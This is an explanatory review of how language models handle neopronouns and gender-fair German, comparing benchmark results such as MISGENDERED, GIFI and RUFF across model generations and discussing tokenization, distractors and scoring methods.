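# Neopronouns and gender-fair rewriting: how language models compare with people

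## Pronouns, gender-fair language and what models are asked to do

Neopronouns are newly coined third-person pronouns, such as English *xe* and *ze* or German *xier*, which some people use for themselves instead of *he*, *she* or *they*. They are one part of gender-fair language, which either avoids gender (gender-neutral language, such as *chairperson* for *chairman*) or makes all genders visible (gender-inclusive language, which matters most in languages like German, where nouns for people carry a gender). Language models, the programs behind chatbots and much of today's machine translation, now have to handle such language. For example, a user may tell a chatbot which pronouns are theirs, a public office may want its German letters to stop addressing only men, or a translator may start from a machine draft that has turned *the students* into male students.

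Because neopronouns are rare, they also help researchers to see whether a model applies the rule of pronoun use or only reproduces familiar words. A model trained on many millions of examples of *him* may put it in the right place from familiarity alone, which is little help with *xem*. Comparing models with people is hard because people also have trouble with new pronouns and disagree about which forms are right.

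### English pronouns

An English third-person pronoun has several forms, one for each grammatical role, which together make up a pronoun set. The neopronoun forms below come from a list that Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022) compiled in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* and that Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) turned into a test for language models in *MISGENDERED*.

| Role in the sentence | Example | he | she | singular they | xe | ze |
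|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (nominative) | ___ called. | he | she | they | xe | ze |
| Object (accusative) | I called ___. | him | her | them | xem | zir |
| Possessive before a noun (dependent) | This is ___ coat. | his | her | their | xyr | zir |
| Possessive on its own (independent) | The coat is ___. | his | hers | theirs | xyrs | zirs |
| Reflexive | Robin taught ___ to drive. | himself | herself | themself | xemself | zirself |

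Some pronoun sets are harder to learn than others. *Her* is both an object and a possessive form, as is *zir*, while *xe* has five different forms. People usually declare a set by its first two forms ("she/her", "xe/xem"), and someone who hears only *xe/xem* can't work out *xyr*. Some people also spell *xyr* as *xir* or *xer*, and *zir* as *hir*.

Singular *they* refers to one person. Its generic use, for someone unspecified ("Somebody left their umbrella"), is centuries old. Its specific use, for a known person ("Sasha forgot their umbrella"), is recent, and many nonbinary people, whose gender is not simply man or woman, have adopted it.

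Nouns and verbs are open classes, which gain new words all the time, while pronouns are a closed class. As Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond She and He*, a review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, pronouns are function words, which are very frequent, almost empty of meaning, and part of a fixed pattern that expresses grammatical relations. Unlike a new noun, a new pronoun needs a whole set of forms and has to displace words that speakers choose without thinking. Pronouns do change, but mostly over long periods. English once used *thee* for one person and *you* for several, and now uses *you* for both. Swedish linguists were already discussing the neopronoun *hen* in the 1960s, and the Swedish Academy's official glossary added it in 2015.

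English pronouns are a more open class than textbooks suggest. Lauscher and her co-authors describe people who use several sets of pronouns, people who use none and prefer their name, and people who build a set from a noun (*star/starself*). They argue that software should therefore be able to handle pronouns it has not encountered before. Neopronouns remain very rare in writing, though. In about 127 million lines of Reddit threads from 2010 to 2021, the same researchers counted 24,697 uses of *themself* and 24 of *xemself*. Hossain and colleagues found masculine pronouns 220 times as often as the *xe* set in C4, a large collection of web text that Google used to train its T5 models.

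Neopronouns are less unusual among transgender and nonbinary people. In *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect*, The Trevor Project (2025) surveyed 12,174 transgender and nonbinary people aged 13 to 24 in the United States, recruited through social media advertisements. Fifteen per cent used only *they/them*. Another 10 per cent used a pronoun that was not among the survey's options, most often *it*, *xe* or *ze*, in various spellings.

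### Why the wrong pronoun matters

Misgendering means referring to a person with a pronoun or other gendered word that is not theirs, whether on purpose or by accident. In the Trevor Project's survey, 46 per cent of the young people said that a lot or most of the people in their lives respected their pronouns. Of these, 11 per cent had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 17 per cent of the others. After adjustment for age, sexual orientation, gender identity and ethnicity, having their pronouns respected was associated with 31 per cent lower odds of an attempt.

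In *Patterns of Pronoun Affirmation Across Social Contexts*, Garcia, Toomey and Abreu (2026) surveyed 319 trans and nonbinary people aged 13 to 22. Those who could go by their pronouns at school as well as among friends had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety than those who could do so mainly among friends. The study found no significant link with suicide attempts, but its sample was probably too small to detect one. Both surveys collected data at a single point in time. Relatives and teachers who use the right pronoun are likely to be supportive in other ways too, and the surveys cannot separate the effect of pronouns from that of other support. They also concern the people in someone's life, so they do not establish how much a chatbot's mistake hurts.

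### The gender of a person and the gender of a noun

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that determine which articles, adjective endings and pronouns go with them. It often matches the gender of the person a noun refers to, but not always. German *das Mädchen* ("the girl") is neuter, so a speaker can correctly continue with *es* (it) as well as *sie* (she). *Der Neuling* ("the newcomer") is masculine but can refer to a person of any gender.

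English has no grammatical gender of this sort. It marks gender in pronouns and a few nouns such as *waitress*, so a writer can often leave a person's gender open by changing a pronoun. A German writer already has to make that choice when picking the article and noun.

Pronouns are not a reliable sign of a person's gender. Hossain and colleagues caution that someone who uses *she* may not have a binary gender identity, and someone who uses *xe* may not have a nonbinary one. A model that has been told a person's pronouns can use the correct forms without guessing the person's gender.

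### One German noun, several ways to be fair

The German masculine noun *Berater* means "adviser" or "counsellor". German writers have long used such nouns for people of any or unknown gender, a habit known as the generic masculine, so *die Berater* can mean a group of male advisers or advisers of any gender. According to Jäggi and colleagues, however, many experiments have shown that masculine forms mainly make readers think of men. Most of the alternatives in the table come from the dictionary that Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher (2024) built for *Building Bridges*, a study of machine translation into German.

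| Approach | One adviser | Several advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine, also the generic masculine | der Berater | die Berater |
| Feminine | die Beraterin | die Beraterinnen |
| Neutral rewording | der/die Beratende | die Beratenden |
| Gender star | der\*die Berater\*in | die Berater\*innen |
| Neosystem (De-e) | de Beratere | die Beraterne |

Neutral rewording uses expressions that do not mark gender. The plural *die Beratenden* ("those advising") is neutral, but in the singular the article marks gender (*der Beratende*, *die Beratende*). A writer can instead use, for example, *die beratende Person* ("the advising person"), where the article is feminine because the noun *Person* is, whatever the person's gender. Writers can also name the team or office rather than the people, or recast the sentence.

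Writers can make a familiar noun gender-inclusive by putting a star, colon or underscore between the stem and the feminine ending, as in *Berater\*in*, *Berater:in* or *Berater_in*. Speakers mark the character with a short pause. The star stands for all genders, whereas the older paired form *Beraterinnen und Berater*, "female and male advisers", leaves out anyone who is neither. The article and the pronoun need the same treatment, which makes the spelling crowded.

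The most extensive proposals, called neosystems, add a fourth grammatical gender to German, with its own articles, endings and pronouns. Lardelli and Gromann (2023) describe several in *Translating non-binary coming-out reports*. In one, called De-e, *der Lehrer* (the teacher) becomes *de Lehrere*. The system covers all four German cases, so *mit dem Berater* (with the adviser) becomes *mit dern Beratere*. Other proposals fall between the gender star and a full neosystem and replace only the gendered ending, as in *Lesx* for *Leser* (reader).

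German has no established counterpart to singular *they*, and *sie* already means both "she" and "they". Many writers repeat the person's name instead. Others use a neopronoun such as *xier*, a blend of *sie* and *er* ("he") with the object forms *xien* and *xiem*.

None of this has become standard. Lardelli and Gromann (2023) reported that the association behind De-e paired it with the pronoun *hen*, but Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) credit the same association with *en* in *GRUFF*, a German test of pronoun use. They found no consensus on which neopronoun belongs with which noun form, so they accept either of the test's two neopronouns after any gender-fair noun. Lardelli and Gromann also found a mixture of strategies, with none clearly dominant, in 41 German-language news articles about the singer Demi Lovato's coming out as nonbinary. Even writers who want to use gender-fair language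 make mistakes. When amateurs reformulated German texts for *The Lou Dataset* (Waldis, Birrer and colleagues, 2024), a professional proofreader had to correct about one reformulation in six.

The disagreement is also political. The Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung (2021), which maintains German spelling, supported gender-fair language as an aim but declined to recommend the star, underscore or colon for its official rules. The 2024 rules still make no provision for the star or the underscore, as the Deutscher Kulturrat noted in *Vielfalt in der Sprache schützen und fördern* (2025). In 2023 the incoming coalition parties in the state of Hesse announced that they would stop the use of such characters in schools, broadcasting and universities. The legal scholar Ulrike Lembke examines this plan in *Verfassungswidrige Anweisung zur Diskriminierung* (2026). This makes models harder to test, because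 a German sentence may have half a dozen defensible gender-fair versions and a model's score depends on how many of them the grader accepts.

### Recalling a word and applying a rule

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The list of tokens is usually made by byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, until the list reaches a set size. Frequent words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) show in *Tokenization Matters* that *he* and *him* are single tokens while *xem* splits into *x* and *em*. A typical model writes one token at a time, using the text so far to give every token on its list a probability of coming next, then picking a likely one. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next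 in a very large body of text. That text contains many examples of *him* but few of *xem*, whose pieces also appear in unrelated words.

In the text "Robin's pronouns are he/him. Robin was late, so I called ___," the right word is *him*. A model can work this out by rule, since the gap refers to Robin, whose pronouns are he/him, and the gap is an object. But *him* is also very common after *I called*, so a model could give the same answer without using the first sentence. It would then have recalled a surface form, the word as spelled, without using the rule that selects it.

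If the declared pronouns are *xe/xem* instead, the same rule gives *xem*, but word frequency now favours *him*, *her* or *them*. A model that writes *xem* has at least used the declaration, so writing *xem* is better evidence that it follows the rule than writing *him* was.

A correct *xem* still does not prove that the model knows the rule, because *xem* appears a few words earlier and the model can copy it without knowing that it is an object form. Asking for the possessive rules out plain copying, but if the declaration gave only *xe/xem*, the model must have met *xyr* before, just as a person would. A wrong answer may then come from not knowing the word rather than the rule. Names also make the results harder to interpret, because a model may have learned to expect *he* after John whatever pronouns the text declares. Hossain and colleagues found signs of such memorised associations.

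### The tasks

Supplying a declared form means filling a gap with the correct form from a person's stated pronoun set, as in the example with Robin. Pronoun fidelity means reusing the pronoun that a text has given for a person, regardless of who else it mentions. Testers make this harder by placing distractors, which are sentences about someone else with a different pronoun, between the introduction and the gap. In pronoun resolution, also called coreference resolution, the model has to work out whom a pronoun already in the text refers to. Rewriting turns gendered text into gender-fair text in the same language, and a program that does this is a rewriter, whether it uses hand-written rules or is a trained model. Translation into gender-fair language means translating a text into another language without adding a gender that the original left open or changing one that it gave. In post-editing,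 a human translator corrects machine translation.

Two scoring methods are common. In forced-choice scoring, the tester offers a few fixed options, such as *er*, *sie*, *en* and *xier*, and counts the one the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Mewes and colleagues average the probability over each option's tokens, since options that split into more tokens would otherwise be at a disadvantage. Forced choice is quick and gives an unambiguous answer, but it cannot show whether the model would have produced *xier* unprompted. For longer output, researchers often use word error rate (WER), the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into a reference text, divided by the length of that reference. A low rate means the output is close to that particular reference, but an acceptable alternative such as *Beratende* counts as an error where the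 reference has *Berater\*innen*.

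## Giving a person's declared pronoun in the right form

Choosing the right form of a person's declared pronoun is the simplest of the pronoun tasks. The text gives the person's full pronoun set and mentions nobody else, so the model only has to pick the form that fits the grammatical role.

Hossain and colleagues illustrate the task with a person called Aamari, introduced by the sentence "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself." The table gives a slightly shortened sentence with a gap for each of the five forms, and the answers of GPT-J, an open language model from 2021.

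| Role of the gap | Text after the declaration | Right form | GPT-J's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion. | Xe | He |
| Object | Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___? | xem | her |
| Possessive before a noun | Aamari published a book. Please go to ___ book signing. | xyr | their |
| Possessive on its own | Aamari takes great photos. The beautiful photo here is ___. | xyrs | his |
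| Reflexive | Aamari wants to drive ___ to work. | xemself | xemself |

In the second row, the gap refers to Aamari, so the word has to come from the *xe* set. It follows *lend it to*, so it has to be an object form. The declaration doesn't label its five forms, but by convention they run in the same order as *he/him/his/his/himself*, so the object form is the second one, *xem*. Someone who has never seen a neopronoun can work this out by lining up the two lists.

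GPT-J picked the right grammatical form in all five rows because the scoring allowed no other result. Hossain and colleagues used forced choice, and for each gap they offered only pronouns in the required form, such as *him*, *her*, *them*, *xem* and *zir* for an object. Their benchmark therefore tests whether a model chooses from the right person's pronoun set, but not whether it can choose the right form.

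### The 2023 results

That benchmark, MISGENDERED, combines fifty sentence templates (ten for each form) with 500 American first names, eleven pronoun sets and fourteen ways of wording the declaration, which makes about 3.8 million test items. The eleven sets are *he*, *she*, *they* and eight neopronouns. Hossain and colleagues ran it on 19 models that were small even for 2023, the largest having about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

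On average, the models chose the declared pronoun 75.9 per cent of the time for *he* and *she*, 34.2 per cent for singular *they* and 7.7 per cent for neopronouns. Random guessing among the eleven options would be right about 9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the models were on neopronouns. Among neopronouns, accuracy was highest for *thon* (18.1 per cent) and *xe* (14.1 per cent) and lowest for *vi* (1.0 per cent).

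Accuracy varies widely around these averages, especially for *they*. In the OPT family of models, accuracy on *they* rose from 21.2 per cent with 350 million parameters to 94.2 per cent with 6.7 billion, but the larger model got only 11.9 per cent on neopronouns.

Even the good scores on *he* and *she* came partly from models following the person's name instead of the declared pronoun. When the declared pronoun was *he*, the models chose it 92.1 per cent of the time for people with male names and 34.7 per cent for people with female names. When it was *she*, they chose it 91.4 per cent of the time for people with female names and 44.2 per cent for people with male names.

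Rarity in the training text is the obvious explanation for the neopronoun scores, but raw counts can be misleading. In C4, the string *co* occurs in 172 million documents and *xe* in only 2.5 million, yet the models scored 2.1 per cent on *co* and 14.1 per cent on *xe*. Many of those documents use *co* for something else, such as an abbreviation for Colorado, so the models had seen the string often but rarely as a pronoun.

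#### Adding examples to the prompt

Hossain and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting, which means putting solved examples before the question. The examples used different sentences, names and pronouns from those in the test question, so they could only show the model that it should use the declared forms, not supply the missing word.

Adding examples to the prompt helped a good deal. LLaMA-7B's score on neopronouns rose from 16.5 per cent without examples to 51.6 with two and 64.7 with twenty. GPT-J and the largest OPT model peaked at 45.4 and 38.8 per cent with six examples, then fell back to around 31 with twenty. Two examples with other pronouns tripled LLaMA-7B's score, so part of its original failure was probably that it didn't follow the declaration even though it could, rather than that it didn't know the word.

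Adding twenty examples to the prompt also lowered accuracy on *they*, from 94.2 to 68.6 per cent for OPT and from 92.5 to 80.7 per cent for LLaMA. Perhaps a prompt full of unusual pronouns lowers the probability a model gives to an ordinary one, though the study doesn't test this.

### What splitting a word into pieces does

Neopronouns are difficult for language models because they are rare and because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, tend to split them into more pieces. Ovalle and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open models, uses an average of 1.20 tokens for each form of *he* and *she* and 1.87 for each neopronoun form. It splits *xirself* (the study spells the set *xe/xem/xir/xirs/xirself*) into *x*, *ir* and *self*.

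The model has learned about *x* and *ir* mostly from words unrelated to the pronouns. To write *xem*, it must first rate *x* as a likely continuation of *lend it to*, even though the next word hardly ever begins with *x*.

If that account is right, models should fail to treat *xe* as a pronoun at all, regardless of whose pronoun it is. Ovalle and colleagues tested whether four Pythia models preferred the right form within a pronoun set (*She went to the store*, not *Hers went to the store*) and whether they preferred a sentence with a stray word such as *the* or *these* before the pronoun. For *xe*, the models chose the wrong form in 76 to 80 per cent of cases and the sentence with the stray word in 85 to 95 per cent. For *he*, they did so in 3 to 8 per cent and 4 to 24 per cent. Misgendering also tended to accompany these errors, with moderate correlations of −0.45 to −0.63 between choosing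 the declared pronoun and making either error.

Correlation alone can't separate the effect of splitting a word from the effect of its rarity, because rare words are both split and badly learned. The study's two remedies come closer to doing so. In the first, the researchers added the *xe* forms to the model's token list as whole words and then trained the model further. In the second, they trained only the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into the numbers the model computes with. They reasoned that the model had already learned how English pronouns behave and needed to learn only that a few new words belong with them.

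The training text came from 462,345 Wikipedia biographies, and the researchers replaced *he* and *she* with *xe* in 10 to 50 per cent of it. The table shows how often the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, then chose *xe* where the text declared it as the person's pronoun.

| Further training | 10 per cent *xe* texts | 50 per cent *xe* texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary | 14.5 | 14.1 |
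| Whole-word tokens | 37.8 | 26.7 |
| Embedding layer only | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| Whole-word tokens and embedding layer only | 53.6 | 58.4 |

The study's main result is a rise from 14.1 per cent with ordinary further training to 58.4 per cent with both remedies together, when half the texts use *xe*. Under ordinary training, which left the word split into pieces, five times as many *xe* texts made no difference. This suggests that rarity is not the whole problem.

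The model that reached 58.4 per cent accuracy on *xe* became less accurate on *he*, falling from 96.8 to 77.5 per cent, and on *she*, falling from 71.6 to 58.2. Ovalle and colleagues regard such a loss as acceptable where it greatly helps the worst-served group, but add that the people affected should have a say in the trade-off. Combining the two remedies did not always work best. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 10 per cent *xe* texts, whole-word tokens alone reached 45.0 per cent, compared with 36.3 for both remedies together and 17.9 for ordinary training.

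Token splitting doesn't fully explain the results either. Pythia's tokenizer keeps *ey* and *em* whole and splits *thon* in two, but in the MISGENDERED results *thon* scored highest among the neopronouns and *ey* scored below *xe*. This is only a rough check, because the models in that test don't all share a tokenizer. Models may handle a pronoun kept as one token no better than a split one if that token usually means something else.

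### The same task in 2025

By the summer of 2025 the best models had largely solved the task. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran an updated benchmark, MISGENDERED+, on five models in the versions available that July. They kept the five forms and eleven pronoun sets, and tested each model with and without examples in the prompt. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

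| Model | *he*, no examples | *they*, no examples | *xe*, no examples | All sets, no examples | All sets, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 96.3 | 98.2 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 90.2 | 99.1 | 100 | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 87.3 | 94.2 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen-Turbo (Alibaba) | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 | 66.9 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 46.5 | 27.8 | 88.5 |

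These numbers contradict parts of the paper's discussion, which lists *xe* and *ze* among the pronouns that the leading models still struggle with. GPT-4o got 96.1 and 97.1 per cent on them, and Claude 4 Sonnet 100 and 99.4. The discussion also calls the best models "near-human", but the study had no human participants, and neither benchmark measured how often people get these gaps right. Many people stumble over a new pronoun in speech, so 97 per cent may well be above the average for people who have just read *xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself* for the first time.

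Comparisons with the 2023 results also need some care, because Hossain and colleagues used forced choice, whereas the 2025 models answered through their makers' ordinary interfaces and so presumably had to write the pronoun. Writing is harder in one respect, since a model can choose the right set of pronouns but write the wrong form. This seems to have hurt the weaker models. Qwen-Turbo scored above 91 per cent on subject and object forms but 52.0 on reflexives and 34.2 on possessives that stand alone, such as *xyrs*. GPT-4o's lowest score was 90.4, on reflexives.

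According to Ovalle and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 3, the predecessors of the two leading models, used the same kind of tokenizer as Pythia. The newer models probably still split *xem* into pieces. If so, splitting makes neopronouns harder to learn but does not stop a large, well-trained model from using them.

#### DeepSeek-V3's strange scores

Without examples, DeepSeek-V3 got 27.8 per cent. It scored only 21.0 per cent on *he* and 15.7 on *she*, and did best on *thon*, at 70.0, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a model that struggled with rare pronouns. Two years earlier, far smaller models got about 75 per cent on *he* under forced-choice scoring, which prevented them from answering in the wrong format.

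With examples, DeepSeek-V3 rose to 88.5 per cent overall and to 99.7 on *they*. Examples show a model both which word to choose and what an answer should look like. On another task in the same study, which required a single-letter reply, DeepSeek-V3 reached 95.1 per cent without examples. That task is easier, so the comparison is not proof, but the scores suggest that without examples it often replied in a form the grading program did not accept, such as a whole sentence instead of one word.

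Tang and colleagues suggest instead that DeepSeek and Alibaba train on less English and put less effort into inclusive English usage. This might explain some of the Qwen models' trouble with neopronouns, but it doesn't easily explain why a model would fail on *he* and then get nearly every *they* right after a few examples. The raw replies would settle the matter. Until someone publishes them, the 27.8 per cent is better evidence about the effect of one prompt than about DeepSeek-V3's grasp of pronouns.

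### From pronoun to gender

In the single-letter task, the model instead reads a short text such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and answers whether the person is most likely male, female or non-binary. Tang and colleagues built 19,800 such items, many of which pair a pronoun with a name that suggests another gender.

GPT-4o gave the expected answer 99.2 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V3 95.1, Claude 4 Sonnet 91.4, Qwen2.5 88.9 and Qwen-Turbo 85.3. Most of Claude's errors involved people with a female name and the pronoun *he*. It gave the expected answer, male, for only 41.7 per cent of these cases, against 98.5 per cent when the name was male. Qwen2.5 had the same weakness, giving the expected answer for 52.8 per cent of the cases with a female name and *he*.

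This may also explain why Claude was less accurate on *he* than on *xe* in the earlier table. For *xe* it has only the declaration to go by, whereas for *he* a female name can suggest *she*. Familiar pronouns were easier than neopronouns for models in 2023, but the best models of 2025 seem to have more trouble with a familiar pronoun attached to an unexpected name than with a neopronoun.

One weakness of the task is that it counts *non-binary* as the right answer for every neopronoun, although Hossain and colleagues pointed out that people who use *xe* need not be nonbinary. A cautious reader might decline to answer, but the format doesn't allow that. The task therefore measures how strongly a model links pronouns to gender categories when a name suggests a different gender, and people who use *xe* may not want a model to score high on it.

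### When the model writes freely

Filling a marked gap after an explicit declaration is about the easiest version of the task. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) removed both the declaration and the gap. They took 200 sentence openings that already use a pronoun, rewrote each one with each of the eleven pronoun sets, and had 22 models continue the text. They then measured how many of the pronouns in the continuation belong to the set used in the opening.

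Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.75 over the eleven sets, GPT-4o 0.73 and GPT-4 0.65. The old GPT-2 got 0.22 and Zephyr, a small open model, 0.19. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored far below their 97 per cent on gaps because a continuation can replace the declared pronoun or leave it out. After an opening in which Sophia's pronoun is *vi*, GPT-2 wrote that "she found herself" at literary festivals. After an opening about an auditor who reads a book "by emself", GPT-4o wrote that the auditor would give feedback independently, without using a pronoun.

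Unlike using the wrong pronoun, leaving the pronoun out doesn't misgender anyone. It is ordinary English, and a careful writer might do it on purpose. Almost half of the continuations by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had no pronoun, which lowered its accuracy. The accuracy scores therefore understate how often models avoid misgendering, though a user who wants to see *xe* used will not be satisfied with a model that always avoids it.

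When models replaced a neopronoun, they tended to turn *xe* and *ze* into *she*, and *ae*, *co* and *thon* into *he*. Some, such as GPT-4, occasionally used *they*, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so most often. Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes changed a pronoun to fit a name. For example, when an opening used *his* for Sophia, it continued with *her*, which would misgender a man named Sophia. Names influenced pronouns in the same way in the single-letter task.

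Shan and colleagues' appendix states that even the most advanced models rarely exceed 0.50 on the less common neopronouns. This can hardly be true in general of the top two models. Even if Claude 4 Sonnet had been perfect on *he*, *she* and *they*, it would have needed about 0.66 on the eight neopronouns to reach its average of 0.75 over all eleven sets. One of the benchmark's own openings also uses a wrong form, "aer gained some fame", although the subject form in that set is *ae*.

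The index turns these accuracies into a recognition score,

GDR = 1 / (1 + σ/μ),

where μ is a model's mean accuracy over the eleven sets and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the accuracies differ from one another. Claude 4 Sonnet leads with 0.80 and GPT-2 comes last with 0.27. The formula rewards evenness, to the point that a model with 10 per cent accuracy on every set would have σ = 0 and a perfect score of 1. For the question of whether people get their pronouns, the plain averages are the better guide.

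Models have trouble even with *they* in longer texts. *ProText* (Kotek, Bowler and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short English texts in April 2025, once as journalism and once as humour. Where a text used *he* or *she*, the models changed the person's gender less than 5 per cent of the time. Where it used *they* or no pronoun, they often introduced *he* or *she*, usually following a stereotype. One text refers to a Mrs. Thompson as *they* throughout. In its news version, GPT-4o wrote that "she has meticulously managed all details" but kept *they* inside a quotation. The same model scored 98.2 per cent on *they* in the gap test. The title *Mrs.* strongly suggests *she*, and nobody had declared Mrs. Thompson's pronouns, but people often have to learn someone's pronoun from such use alone.

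### Models of 2026

All the strong results above come from models that are now more than a year old, and no MISGENDERED or MISGENDERED+ results appear to be public for their successors. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people with recent systems, including the largest available Claude, GPT and Gemini models and open ones such as Kimi K3, but on a related task, deciding whether a given *they* is singular or plural. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet already scored about 97 per cent on the gap test in 2025, so it would probably show little about today's best models, and testing their free writing would probably show more.

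One study from October 2026, *Who Gets Unmasked?*, does use declared neopronouns, though with smaller models of an unusual type. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in an order that the program decides, instead of writing from left to right. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave two such models, LLaDA and Dream, 600 prompts that declare *she*, *he*, *they*, *xe*, *ey* or *fae*, and counted how many pronouns in the text that followed came from another set. They also propose a way to reduce gender stereotypes in stories, which needs no further training. Before the model fills in anything else, the program inserts *she*, *he* or *they*, chosen in set proportions. In stories about people in various occupations, the main character's gender matched the inserted pronoun 99 per cent of the time. Inserting a declared *xe* first might help in the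 same way, but the story experiments did not include neopronouns.

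## Keeping pronouns straight when several people are mentioned

Gap tests such as MISGENDERED mention only one person, so the model never has to work out whose pronoun to use. Most real texts mention several people. Tests of pronoun fidelity check whether a model can keep their pronouns apart. These tests provide the clearest evidence that people outperform the models tested.

The first two sentences of the example below come from a sample item in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026). The third is a clearer version of the original.

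| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Introduction | The bartender thought the day was going badly for xem. |
| Distractor | The customer was happy because the new shoes fit her well. |
| Gap | The bartender hoped that a strong drink would earn ___ a bigger tip. |

The right answer is *xem*, because the gap refers to the bartender and the introduction used *xem* for the bartender. The customer's *her* is closer to the gap and far more common in English, but it refers to the wrong person. Like most texts, this one uses a pronoun without first stating the person's pronouns, so a reader who has never seen *xem* has to infer from the sentence that it refers to the bartender.

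### The RUFF benchmark

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, introduced the task and a large test for it, RUFF. Each item is a very short story about a person identified only by occupation. Each of the 60 occupations has a counterpart who appears in the distractors, such as a taxpayer for an accountant or a child for a librarian. The stories use four pronoun sets (*he*, *she*, singular *they* and *xe*) in three forms (subject, object and possessive before a noun). Because nobody has a name, a female name can't make a model switch from *he* to *she*, as happened in the gap tests, though occupations carry stereotypes of their own.

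The introductions and distractors are about general matters such as hunger, sleep and mood, so they fit any occupation. The researchers wrote the gap sentences separately for each occupation, so that the gap could refer to only one of the two people. For example, of an accountant and a taxpayer, only the accountant can have "charges for preparing tax returns". A story has up to five distractors, all about the same second person, whose pronoun always differs from the first person's. The first distractor introduces that person, and the others use only the pronoun, as in ordinary storytelling.

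These parts combine into more than 5 million items. Gautam and colleagues ran the models on three random samples of 2,160 items for each number of distractors. One of the researchers and another annotator each filled in the gaps in the same 600 items, 100 for each number of distractors from none to five. Each got 99.8 per cent right, making one mistake, and the two mistakes were on different items.

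The study covered 37 model variants from nine families, with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters. The newest dated from 2023. For 29 of them, the researchers used forced choice, filling the gap with each of the four pronouns in turn and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the complete stories. The other eight can follow instructions, and the researchers asked them the question in a written prompt.

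### When the story has only one person

With no introduction, any of the four pronouns could fill the gap, and all the models tended to prefer *he*. With an introduction and no distractor, every model beat the 25 per cent accuracy of random guessing, and the best, MosaicBERT, reached 95 per cent. Overall accuracy was highest for *he*, lower for *she*, and lower again for *they* and *xe*.

Decoder-only and encoder-only language models behaved differently on this test. A decoder-only model, the design behind today's chatbots, reads from left to right and learns by predicting the next token. An encoder-only model, such as BERT, reads the whole text at once and learns by filling in blanked-out words, which makes it better suited to analysing text than to writing it. Without distractors, encoder-only models matched decoder-only models many times their size. RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters,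 scored 86 per cent, while a decoder-only OPT model of the same size scored 55 per cent and one with 66 billion parameters scored 83 per cent.

Model size mattered most for *xe*. Every OPT and Pythia model with fewer than 2.7 billion parameters scored below chance on it, and the smallest Pythia models scored close to zero. Decoder-only models with at least 6.7 billion parameters did better on *xe* than on singular *they*, and the Llama model with 13 billion parameters scored 96 per cent on *xe*. Most encoder-only models also did better on *xe* than on *they*. BERT-large, for example, scored 78 per cent on *xe* and 60 per cent on *they*.

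In 2023, Hossain and colleagues found the reverse for an OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, which did far better on *they* than on neopronouns. Gautam and colleagues suggest that decoder-only models may begin to generalise to new pronouns at about this size. They add that the apparent jump could come from the scoring, since accuracy rises only once the right answer overtakes all the others, even if the model has been improving gradually. They also note that people find *they* harder to process when it refers to a specific, known person.

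The tasks in the two tests also differ. In MISGENDERED, the model had to pick the declared set from eleven. RUFF offers four options, and the exact form needed already appears in the introduction, so the model can copy it. Models may also do worse with *they* because its much more common plural use can lead them to look for a group, whereas *xe* has no other use in a story like this.

### What one more person does

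Adding one distractor, a plain statement about somebody else, lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. The two people who took the test had almost no trouble with the distractors.

Decoder-only models got steadily worse with each further distractor. With five, the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters was right 37 per cent of the time, while guessing between the two pronouns in the story would be right half the time. Encoder-only models did worst with one distractor and then partly recovered. MosaicBERT was still right 87 per cent of the time with five distractors, although it is about 500 times smaller than the Llama 2 model.

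Gautam and colleagues offer two possible reasons. An encoder-only model can relate words in both directions, which may help it connect the bartender in the last sentence with the bartender in the first. A decoder-only model is trained to predict the next word, which may teach it to favour words it has just seen. These were only hypotheses, because the study examined the models' answers and not their internal workings. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, have since found a mechanism inside newer decoder-only models that repeats the latest pronoun.

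The scoring may also explain part of the difference. For a decoder-only model, the words before the gap have the same probability whichever pronoun fills it, so they don't affect the choice. To score an encoder-only model, researchers blank out each token of the story in turn and combine the probabilities the model gives to the missing tokens. Putting *xem* in the gap makes the *xem* in the introduction easier to predict, and putting *her* there makes the *her* in the distractor easier to predict. When there are several distractors, though, the model can already predict each *her* from the others, so putting another in the gap helps less. More distractors would then favour the right answer, which fits the partial recovery. Neither RUFF nor its German successor tests this directly, but Mewes and colleagues, who found nearly the same curves in German, also mention the scoring method as a likely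 cause.

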